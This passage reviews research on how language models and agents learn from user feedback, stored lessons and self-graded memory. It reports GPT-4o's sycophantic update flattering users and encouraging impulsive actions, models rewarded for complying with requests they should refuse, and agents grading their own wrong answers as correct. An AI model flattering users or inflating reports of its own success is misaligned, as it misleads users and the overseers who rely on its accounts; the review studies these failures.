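Users also reveal what they think of an answer in their next message, for instance by repeating the question or asking for a missing detail. This implicit feedback is much more common than ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

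Praise was rare, and in both collections the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused, so a system that learned from praise would learn to comply with such requests more often. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

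Liu and colleagues tested whether small language models could learn from such messages. When they trained one model, Vicuna, to repeat praised answers and avoid criticised ones, its results barely changed on short questions and got worse on harder ones. Another, Mistral, did better on the short questions.

They then tried using the content of the complaints. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote the criticised answers, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view, and the small models learned from the rewritten answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. With complaints from WildChat, the scores were as follows:

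| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from scratch | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten using the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints improved answers to the short questions but worsened answers to the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because WildBench questions are already clear, and such training teaches a model to guess at users' unstated wishes instead of following instructions.

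In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give an example of how spurious credit assignment could happen. Someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A system that trains on the corrected answer will learn to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta, because it credits the recipe with a success that depended on one person's diet. Their software classified only 48% of the feedback it found in real conversations as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and they excluded the rest.

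Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the remaining feedback has value that automated judges overlook. They asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. It also helped when the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. In a smaller set of those tests, a full explanation of how to fix the error raised the smaller model's success rate by 32 points. Saying only that the answer was wrong, roughly what a thumbs-down does, raised it by 10 points.

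A strong language model then compared the two improved answers. In real conversations where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, this judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, with ties counted as errors. Judges also did worse on errors that a model couldn't fix without help. One judge chose the right answer 88% of the time when the larger model could fix the error alone, but 72% when the model needed feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback led to more changes in content, while the judge tended to favour changes in style.

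This is a serious problem for studies that rely on such judges. As Frauen and colleagues point out, when a judge is biased, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise. But the reply also has weaknesses. In real conversations, a complaint counted as "fixed" if another automated judge rated the new answer as having dealt with it, which favors a model that has seen the complaint. A human check agreed well with this judge on the inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) but poorly on real conversations (0.24).

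The two studies also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and showed that feedback helps a model correct the answer that prompted it. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on feedback improves a model's first answers to new questions. Both findings could be true, because a complaint may be very useful in the conversation where it arose but misleading in others. A better test would be to train one model with feedback and another without it, then have randomly assigned users judge their answers.

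### GPT-4o's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, the chatbot that about 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

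OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information about a user.

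According to the second account, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, someone shows a chatbot a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings, or another new signal with the same scores, make up 25% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, so either signal would pass a test on its own. If both are added at 25% each, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

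OpenAI called this an early assessment. It said the ratings can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did so. Neither account reports a test of the same update without the ratings, which would show how much they contributed.

The offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its changed tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

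Randomisation could not have prevented this mistake. OpenAI's A/B tests tracked thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, and usage. Such tests can correctly measure how a new model affects ratings, but the ratings were also one of the training signals, so the tests partly confirmed that the model had become better at getting the ratings it was trained to get. Correcting for who leaves ratings would not have been enough either, if most people prefer flattery when they rate an answer. In that case, training correctly credits the flattery for the thumbs-up, and the mistake is treating a thumbs-up as a measure of good advice. The episode also weakens Cursor's argument about unforgiving users, since the people in the A/B test seemed to like a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

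Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models before release, and improve its offline and A/B tests. In the first account, it said it was changing how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

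Long-term satisfaction is a better goal, but measuring it can bring back selective observation. People who stop using ChatGPT because they no longer trust it won't give later ratings, so an average over the remaining users would make a flattering model look better than it is. To avoid this, OpenAI could keep randomly chosen users on each version for several months and count those who leave, much as an advertiser running a randomised holdout counts people who never buy.

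## Agents that write lessons from lucky and unlucky runs

Cursor changes Composer's weights every few hours, but most companies that use a language model can't retrain it. An agent built on such a model can still learn by writing lessons, which are rules or advice that it stores in memory after a run and reads before later ones. People can read these lessons and delete the bad ones, which is hard to do with weights. But a lesson is more likely to reflect luck, because an agent can write one after a single run, while each of Cursor's updates combines a large batch of interactions.

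Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a system of this kind, which works in a loop:

1. Before a task, software searches the memory for the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the record of the run and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. A model writes a few lessons. After a success, its instructions ask what worked. After a failure, they ask why the run failed and how to prevent that.
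5. The new lessons join the old ones in memory.

In *ReasoningBank*, a Google Research article, Yan and Lee (2026) describe how an agent that gets stuck on an endlessly loading page might learn from the failure to check which page it is on before loading more results. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the ReasoningBank system raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and those of two other models by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points.

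Step 4 risks outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Psychologists described it in people in 1988. Suppose one tool has succeeded in 210 of 240 runs and another in 145 of 240. If the first tool fails on its next run, its success rate falls from 87.5% to 87.1%, and it is still a much better choice than the second. If the agent wrote a lesson blaming the tool for the failure, it would greatly exaggerate what one run can show.

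### One chance failure in 256 invented tasks

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether lessons of this kind change an agent's next decision. Each of the 256 tasks, such as backing up files or sending invoices, came with two tools that cost the same. A log showed the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, so one more result could not change which tool had the higher success rate.

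Nakayashiki then scripted a previous run in which an agent called one of the tools, and the call either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. The experimenter assigned the outcome, so every task had all four combinations of tool and outcome. A language model wrote a lesson from the run, following a slightly modified version of ReasoningBank's instructions. Finally, a fresh session of the same model, the reader, received the log, the previous run's result and one note from memory. It then named the tool it would call first in the next run.

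All readers of a given task and result had the same information except for the note. It was either the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an order to always use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the design and the analysis code before running the experiment on 11 models, which gave 90,084 valid answers. The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool:

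| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant note | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 11.2% |

After a chance failure of the better tool, readers chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases with the lesson and in 0.4% with the irrelevant note. Hearing about the failure could itself put a reader off the better tool, so the main measure is a difference-in-differences. It takes the change between success and failure among readers with the lesson, and subtracts the same change among readers with the irrelevant note:

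$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Nakayashiki reports this as +0.112, with a 95% interval from +0.097 to +0.126.

The lesson had almost no effect on its own. When readers saw the lesson from the failure but were told that the previous run had succeeded, only 0.2% chose the worse tool. This limits the direct harm. An agent that uses the tool from the earlier example 1,000 times will see about 125 failures. If it switches to the worse tool for one run after 11.6% of them, it will make about 15 switches and suffer about four extra failures. It would suffer more if it never went back to the better tool, and health apps risk the same early-stopping error.

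Not every switch was a clear mistake. The effect was +0.042 in the half of the tasks where the record stated that failures were independent, one-off events, and +0.181 in the half where it did not. Without that statement, a reader could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken, so less than a fifth of the average effect comes from tasks in which switching was plainly wrong. Even in the other tasks, the lesson added no new facts, and the same models almost never switched when they had the irrelevant note instead.

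Lucky successes of the worse tool had hardly any effect (+0.002 on the same measure, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.005). In this experiment, then, chance helped the worse tool mainly because agents falsely blamed the better one for unlucky failures. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference, because asking why a run failed presupposes that the agent did something wrong. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log contains evidence against the worse tool. The experiment did not include readers without a log, who would have less reason to doubt a lesson that praised the worse tool.

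### Good advice in the wrong place

Some lessons that misled readers contained sensible advice. In one backup task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. The reader applied this at the start of the next run, when nothing had failed yet, and chose the worse tool. The writer could have stated more clearly when the advice applied, but the reader also ignored the limit the lesson did give. Nakayashiki's design can't separate the two faults, because each model read only its own lessons.

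Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a better lesson after a similar failure: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". It advised keeping the more reliable tool. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure. GPT-6 Luna did so in 3% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5%. The other six models did so more often, as the first column of figures below shows:

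| Model | ReasoningBank's instructions | Irrelevant note | With a note on judging the decision | One instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
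| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Searching lessons for the name of the worse tool would be a poor way to find the harmful ones. Two thirds of the lessons Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after chance failures named that tool but misled no reader, while none of Grok 4.7's named it. A security test that plants orders to use the worse tool would also miss part of the problem. Kimi K3 never followed the order in 1,024 attempts and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, yet lessons from chance failures misled both models.

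The last two columns show two attempts to fix the instructions. The first added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, which lowered the average from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second gave the writer the same instruction after successes as after failures, and told it to say so if nothing needed to change. This lowered the average to 3.1%, but it's unclear which of the two changes helped. Neither attempt worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 hardly improved under either.

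The experiment was also an easy test of both fixes, because none of its failures meant that a tool had become less reliable. A writer that attributed every failure to bad luck would have done perfectly, but in real use its lessons would also lead the agent to keep using a tool that had broken.

Making several attempts before writing a lesson might work better. Ouyang and colleagues had a model attempt each task five times, then compare the attempts and look for patterns that held across them. On WebArena, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 48.8% to 51.8%. If a tool works 87.5% of the time, five attempts will include at most one failure in 88% of cases, so a single failure would usually look like an accident. The WebArena test doesn't show how much of the gain came from filtering out luck. Five attempts also take about five times as much compute as one.

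Nakayashiki's experiment covers only one lesson, which a model reads once. The models named a tool but did not run it. They also had no large memory in which good lessons might outweigh bad ones, or bad ones might accumulate. The experiment did not include a note that repeated the failure as a fact without giving advice, which would show whether the advice misled the models or whether reading about the failure twice was enough to mislead them.

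### Replaying a run with a different action

A log records only the outcome of the action taken. Software can sometimes produce the outcome of a different action by restoring the situation just before the decision and taking that action instead. Comparing these two outcomes isolates the effect of the decision much better than comparing two complete runs, which may differ in many other ways.

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tried this with two small language models that played text games, such as finding a coin or following a map. The replays used 102 extra partial runs and produced 19 cases in which two actions from the same point led to different results. From these cases the models wrote seven valid rules, three of which passed a check on eight practice games of each type.

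In 320 test games, the accepted rules lowered the success rate by 1.25 percentage points, or four games, compared with the original instructions. The whole drop came from one model's rule about how to find the coin. With that rule, the model's wins in the coin game fell from 5 of 20 to 1 of 20. The other two accepted rules improved partial scores but didn't change the number of wins. The check also rejected an arithmetic rule that raised wins from 1 of 20 to 2 of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

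A model can write a bad rule from a correct comparison. A replay might show that going south from a certain room was better than going east, but a useful rule also has to specify what feature of the room made south better and when the advice doesn't apply. Ray and Goyal found that the models often copied an irrelevant detail, claimed too much, or wrote something too vague to change any decision. The models could follow good advice, since rules written by people raised their success rate from 15.6% to 20.6% in a separate test. Seven rules from two models with about 7 billion parameters each are little evidence about today's best models, but they show that correct credit for an action isn't enough to produce a good lesson.

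A later system deals with this by storing each correction with the conditions under which it applies. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, give the example of a database query for people aged "at least 18". The agent writes a query for people "over 18" and gets the wrong result. The system tries "18 or over" on the same database, confirms that the result improves, and stores the correction with the condition that the request includes the boundary value. On tasks designed to resemble an earlier one but need a different answer, the memory made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, compared with 34.2% without the stored conditions.

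The method needs a program that can check each result and a situation that the software can restore. It works best when repeating an action always gives the same result, as with a query on an unchanged database. In Nakayashiki's tasks, replaying could make matters worse. If the tool with the 87.5% success rate fails by chance and the software then tries the other tool once, that tool has a 60% chance of succeeding and looking like the fix. Running both tools again would reduce the chance that only the worse one succeeds to about 8%, and repeating the comparison would reduce the error further.

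### Simple credit in a noisy market

An agent's result can depend on many parts, including its plan, its tools and the memories it retrieved. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested different ways of dividing the credit in an agent that allocates money among ten shares. For each decision, the agent uses Thompson sampling to choose one of several ways of retrieving past experience, ranging from retrieving nothing to retrieving many detailed records.

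Under uniform credit, the chosen way of retrieving experience gets the whole result as its reward, whatever else contributed. One alternative estimated each part's contribution with formulas, partly by asking what would have happened without it. The other had a language model help to assign the credit. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability:

| Credit method | Sharpe ratio |
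|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 |
| Language model | 1.49 |
| Formulas | 1.04 |

Uniform credit is often wrong about a single day. If the whole market rises, the agent credits whichever memories it was using. Many of these errors cancel out as long as the agent keeps trying different options. A more elaborate scheme has to estimate several contributions from the same noisy result, and it can make the same mistake every time. Xu and colleagues also found that early luck had lasting harmful effects. When they removed a 15-episode warm-up period, the agent settled too soon on a poor way of retrieving experience, and the ratio fell to 1.25.

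The ranking is uncertain because it rests on five repetitions with the same 28 test episodes. Xu and colleagues also left optional parts out of the main version because those parts lowered the score in these comparisons. A version selected this way tends to look better than it is. The results suggest that trying to explain every result in detail can add errors when there is little data, but they don't show that uniform credit would be best for an agent that can replay its decisions.

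### Keeping the runs and discarding the rules

If many lessons are unreliable, an agent could instead store its past runs and their outcomes, and work out advice again whenever it needs it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) propose this design, called Anti-Persistence, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. For a new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or has a model write advice from them. It deletes the advice after the task.

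The aim is to prevent what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. Suppose a stored rule wrongly tells an agent to search every cupboard before looking on the table. The agent follows the rule and sometimes succeeds anyway. A model that later reads those successful runs may conclude that searching the cupboards first works, and write the rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't help, because the runs it shaped are still in memory.

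Wang and colleagues compared versions that either discarded or stored the advice, on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop):

| Model | Tasks | Success, advice discarded | Success, advice stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

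Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for agents that always read stored runs directly and 49.0% for agents that used stored rules. This seems to conflict with the ReasoningBank results, where stored lessons did better than stored runs. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods of writing lessons, so it may be that neither lessons nor runs are better in general. The results don't show that error reproduction caused the difference. Rules whose ancestors were associated with failure were more often associated with failure themselves, but a rule that agents retrieve mostly for hard tasks will be associated with failure even if it helps.

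Discarding the advice doesn't completely break the loop, because the advice still affects the run that the agent stores. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that confounding remains in the log of outcomes that the agent uses to decide which kind of advice to write, since harder tasks may get more warnings about past mistakes. Comparing only similar tasks reduces this error, as do the random choices the agent makes 10% of the time. But the log omits the probabilities needed for inverse propensity weighting.

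Chance failures could still mislead this agent. To write warnings, the agent's model reads up to five failed runs and at most one successful run, and is told to identify what went wrong. As with ReasoningBank's instructions after a failure, the model has to look for a mistake even if there wasn't one. Five failures are better evidence than one, but a model that sees five failures of a good tool and one success can't tell that the tool usually works.

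### Agents that improved from one-bit verdicts

Despite these problems, agents can learn from very simple feedback. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company, on 97 simulated customer requests to a bank. The agent could search about 700 policy documents and attempted each request four times. After each attempt, it found out only whether it had succeeded, then wrote a lesson for later attempts.

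Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory (about 25 of 388) and 10.3% with it (about 40). The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points. On the first attempt, when the memory was empty or held only lessons from other tasks, the agent with memory solved five tasks and the agent without it solved six. By the fourth attempt, the agent with memory solved 14. When the correct sequence of actions followed a failed attempt, the overall success rate rose to 17.0%.

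All of these verdicts were correct, because a program compared the bank's final records with the right answer. Tablan and colleagues did not study errors in feedback. ReasoningBank has to rely on a model's judgement instead of such a program. Yan and Lee say that it is robust to errors in these judgements, but *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents can score their own wrong answers too highly, which the next section discusses.

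Luck can affect a run's outcome even when the verdict is correct. Nakayashiki's lesson writers also knew the true outcome of each run. In the banking tasks, after Claude Sonnet 5 without memory solved a task once, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 70% of the time. After a failure, the memory system allowed only lessons about what to avoid. This stops an agent from recommending an untested alternative, but the agent may still learn to avoid a sound action that failed by chance.

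The gain shows that the useful lessons outweighed the harmful ones when the agent faced the same tasks again. Facing the same tasks also made it easier to apply each lesson in the right situation than it was in Ray and Goyal's games. Rerunning the test with random failures of the bank's tools, and with new tasks that only resemble the old ones, would show how much of the gain remains.

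## Agents that grade their own stored experience

In the simulated bank, a program accurately reported whether each of the agent's attempts had succeeded. An agent that answers factual questions for a real user usually gets no such report, so it has to judge its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi et al.) studies agents that store each task with their answer and a grade, then read similar stored episodes before a new task. If such an agent grades a wrong answer as right, it credits itself with a false success and may copy the answer later.

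### How inflated grades spread

Let $U$ be an episode's true value (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) and $r$ its grade. The grade's inflation is $b = r - U$. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as right, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the method of checking answers differed between models.

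Asadolahi and colleagues also found that, among wrong memories, the agent reused the most inflated ones most often. A wrong memory's true value is zero, so its inflation equals its grade. Software in that test ranked memories by grade, which made the correlation almost inevitable.

They describe two channels through which inflation increases the influence of wrong memories. The first is retrieval. Suppose the probability of retrieving a memory is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is its stored grade and $T$, the temperature, is low if the software strongly prefers high grades. With $W$ wrong and $R$ right memories, raising the wrong ones' grades from 0 to $b$ multiplies their share of retrievals by

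$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}$$

For example, an agent might store 10 wrong and 90 right memories, with an inflation of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.5. With accurate grades, a right memory has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and a wrong one has a weight of 1, so wrong memories make up 1.5% of retrievals. Inflation raises the weight of each wrong memory to $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, and their share of retrievals to 6.9%. That is about 4.7 times their share under accurate grades, just under the ceiling of about 5.

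The multiplier is a poor guide to the danger. Halving the temperature raises it to 23, but the wrong memories' share falls to 4.8% because the software favors right ones more strongly. With 90 wrong memories and 10 right ones at the original temperature, the multiplier is only 1.6, but the wrong share rises from 55% to 86%.

The second channel is trust. Many agents retrieve memories by similarity to the new task, without using the grade, but they still see the grade and may rely more on memories marked as successes. If an agent gives those memories twice the weight, a wrong memory marked as a success has twice the influence it should. When both channels operate, their effects multiply.

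This second result follows directly from the assumption that agents trust higher grades more, so it has to be tested by experiment. Asadolahi and colleagues used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions about real databases, which an agent answers by writing SQL queries. Before each query, the agent read the four most similar earlier episodes. It failed on 32% of questions when none of the four contained a wrong answer marked as right, and on 61% when all four did. The relationship also held separately among simple, moderate and challenging questions.

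But the difficulty of each database for the agent is a likely confounder. An agent that struggles with one database will have stored wrong answers about it, and will probably fail on the next question about it whatever it reads. Three levels of difficulty are too coarse to rule this out.

The team also argues that errors compound as the agent adds new episodes to its memory. The agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones. If it fails on a share $e$ of questions, the share of wrong episodes among those it approves is

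$$p = \frac{0.76\,e}{0.76\,e + 0.90\,(1-e)}$$

Starting from the 32% failure rate, this gives 28% of approved episodes being wrong. A model in which wrong memories cause further failures predicts 45%, close to the observed 42%. But the agent without memory failed on 47.6% of questions. If it had graded itself as leniently, 43% of its approved episodes would have been wrong even without a feedback loop. The observed share is therefore weak evidence that errors compound.

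### Why a stronger judge may not help

A second model could check the grades, but it may make the same mistakes. Suppose the correction moves each grade part of the way towards the checker's score. Write the checker's error as $\beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ is the share of the agent's inflation that the checker repeats and $\eta$ is error of its own, unrelated to the agent's. The best possible correction of this kind removes the following share of the variance in the inflation:

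$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\eta)}$$

If $\text{Var}(\eta)$ is a quarter of $\text{Var}(b)$, a checker that repeats none of the agent's inflation removes 80% of the variance, and one that repeats 80% of it removes 14%. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, the correction makes the grades worse.

Asadolahi and colleagues require that a checker's scores track the truth and that its errors correlate only weakly with the agent's. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption and describe it as necessary, but by their own formula, a checker that shares some of the agent's errors can still help a little.

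They tested several checkers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded itself. All the figures are correlations:

| Checker | Its scores with the truth | Its errors with the agent's | Corrected grades with the truth (0.22 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
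| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Looking up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4-nano's errors were nearly unrelated to the agent's, but its scores were also nearly unrelated to the truth, and it made the grades worse. The checker that looked up evidence had the most independent errors and the scores most closely related to the truth, so the table can't show how much of its advantage came from independence. None of the GPT models was good at judging these questions, and they would probably have been poor checkers regardless of how their errors related to the agent's.

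Judges that are accurate can share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth roughly

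$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Here $\rho$ was 0.56, so three judges were worth about 1.4. Using the same formula, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about 2.2 on a language-understanding test. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

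Greater independence doesn't always make up for weaker judges. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones, which doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three judges from different companies.

These results are relevant to ReasoningBank, which also relies on a model's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that later versions could use stronger checkers, human feedback or several judges together. However, adding judges that are similar to each other may help little.

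### Checking database queries without the answer

For the database agent, Asadolahi and colleagues built LUCID, a correction that flags queries that crash, take too long or give different results when run twice. It also flags queries that return nothing when the question expects an answer, or that search for a name that isn't in the question, since the agent may have copied it from an old episode. LUCID then lowers the stored grade of the flagged episode without changing the answer.

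Demoting the memories that LUCID flags as wrong helps overall only if more than half of the flags are correct, assuming the harm from demoting a right memory equals the benefit from demoting a wrong one. In the team's tests, 90% of the flags were correct, while about 46% of all episodes were wrong. LUCID missed many wrong answers, but those only kept their existing grades.

| Agent | First run | Second run | Average |
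|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory corrected by LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

All three agents answered the same questions in the same order, and the two with memory differed only in the stored grades. This comparison is much better evidence that inflated grades do harm than the earlier correlation with failures. The 95% intervals for LUCID's gain over self-graded memory were 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first run and 2.1 to 5.6 points in the second. An agent that knows its query has crashed could also write another one, which might help more than demoting the memory. The study did not allow retries so that it could isolate the effect of the grades.

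Self-graded memory still did slightly better than no memory, by 1.6 points. That gain is about as large as the margin of error in the LUCID comparison, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the inflated grades made memory harmful.

Results for other agents are mixed. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four rules for adding episodes to memory, using GPT-4o-mini. The fixed memory contained a small set of correct examples:

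| Rule | Medical records agent | Driving agent | Network security agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing to the fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add only what is truly correct | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Filtering stored experience by a model's approval always worked better than not filtering, but worse than filtering by whether the answer was actually correct. For the driving agent, it also worked worse than adding nothing to the memory. The value of self-grading therefore depends on how often answers that look right are correct, and on how good the memory was to begin with.

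### False associations in stored runs

Even when the grades are correct, a successful run may contain many actions that had nothing to do with its success. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) presents a benchmark of false associations between such actions and success, sorted into three types.

The first kind of confounding is observed confounding, where the record includes the common cause. In simulated household tasks, for example, the need to heat something both makes the software retrieve old runs that mention a microwave and makes going to the microwave the right action. An agent can then learn to go to the microwave whenever a memory mentions one, even if the new task is to cool a tomato.

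In hidden confounding, the common cause is missing from the record. For example, skilled agents may succeed more often and also search rooms in a spiral. If the record doesn't include skill, the spiral seems to be the reason they succeed.

The last type is selection on a common effect. Suppose an online shop has equal numbers of cheap and expensive products, and half of each suit the customer. Its search results show 90% of the products that are both cheap and suitable, 50% of those that are only one, and 10% of those that are neither. Among the products shown, 64% of the cheap ones and 83% of the expensive ones are suitable. An agent that remembers only these products would wrongly conclude that cheap products are less likely to be suitable.

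The benchmark measures how often an agent follows a false association planted in its memory. These are the results for household tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B and four memory systems:

| Memory system | Ordinary tasks solved | Follows observed confounding | Follows hidden confounding | Follows selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
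| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system helped with ordinary tasks but also made the agent much more likely to follow false associations. Part of that increase comes from the test's design, since an agent without memory never reads the planted records. The table shows that agents are vulnerable to misleading memories, but not how often such memories arise in normal use.

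### How well does the benchmark identify causes?

The benchmark's procedure uses the order of events, the rules of each simulated environment and statistical tests to draw a diagram of possible causes. It then looks for pairs of variables that are associated even though no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. It labels a pair observed confounding if a recorded variable influences both, and hidden confounding if nothing in the record explains the association. An effect that the diagram wrongly omits would therefore also count as hidden confounding.

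The check for hidden causes is also doubtful. For the spiral example, the team reports that the association with success persists when the search pattern is held fixed, but a pattern that doesn't vary across runs can't be correlated with anything.

For conversations and shopping, a language model rewrote the records to show what would have happened under different conditions, so those tests reflect the model's predictions more than real outcomes. The benchmark also derives 10,545 shopping pairs from 81 recorded runs, so many pairs must overlap.

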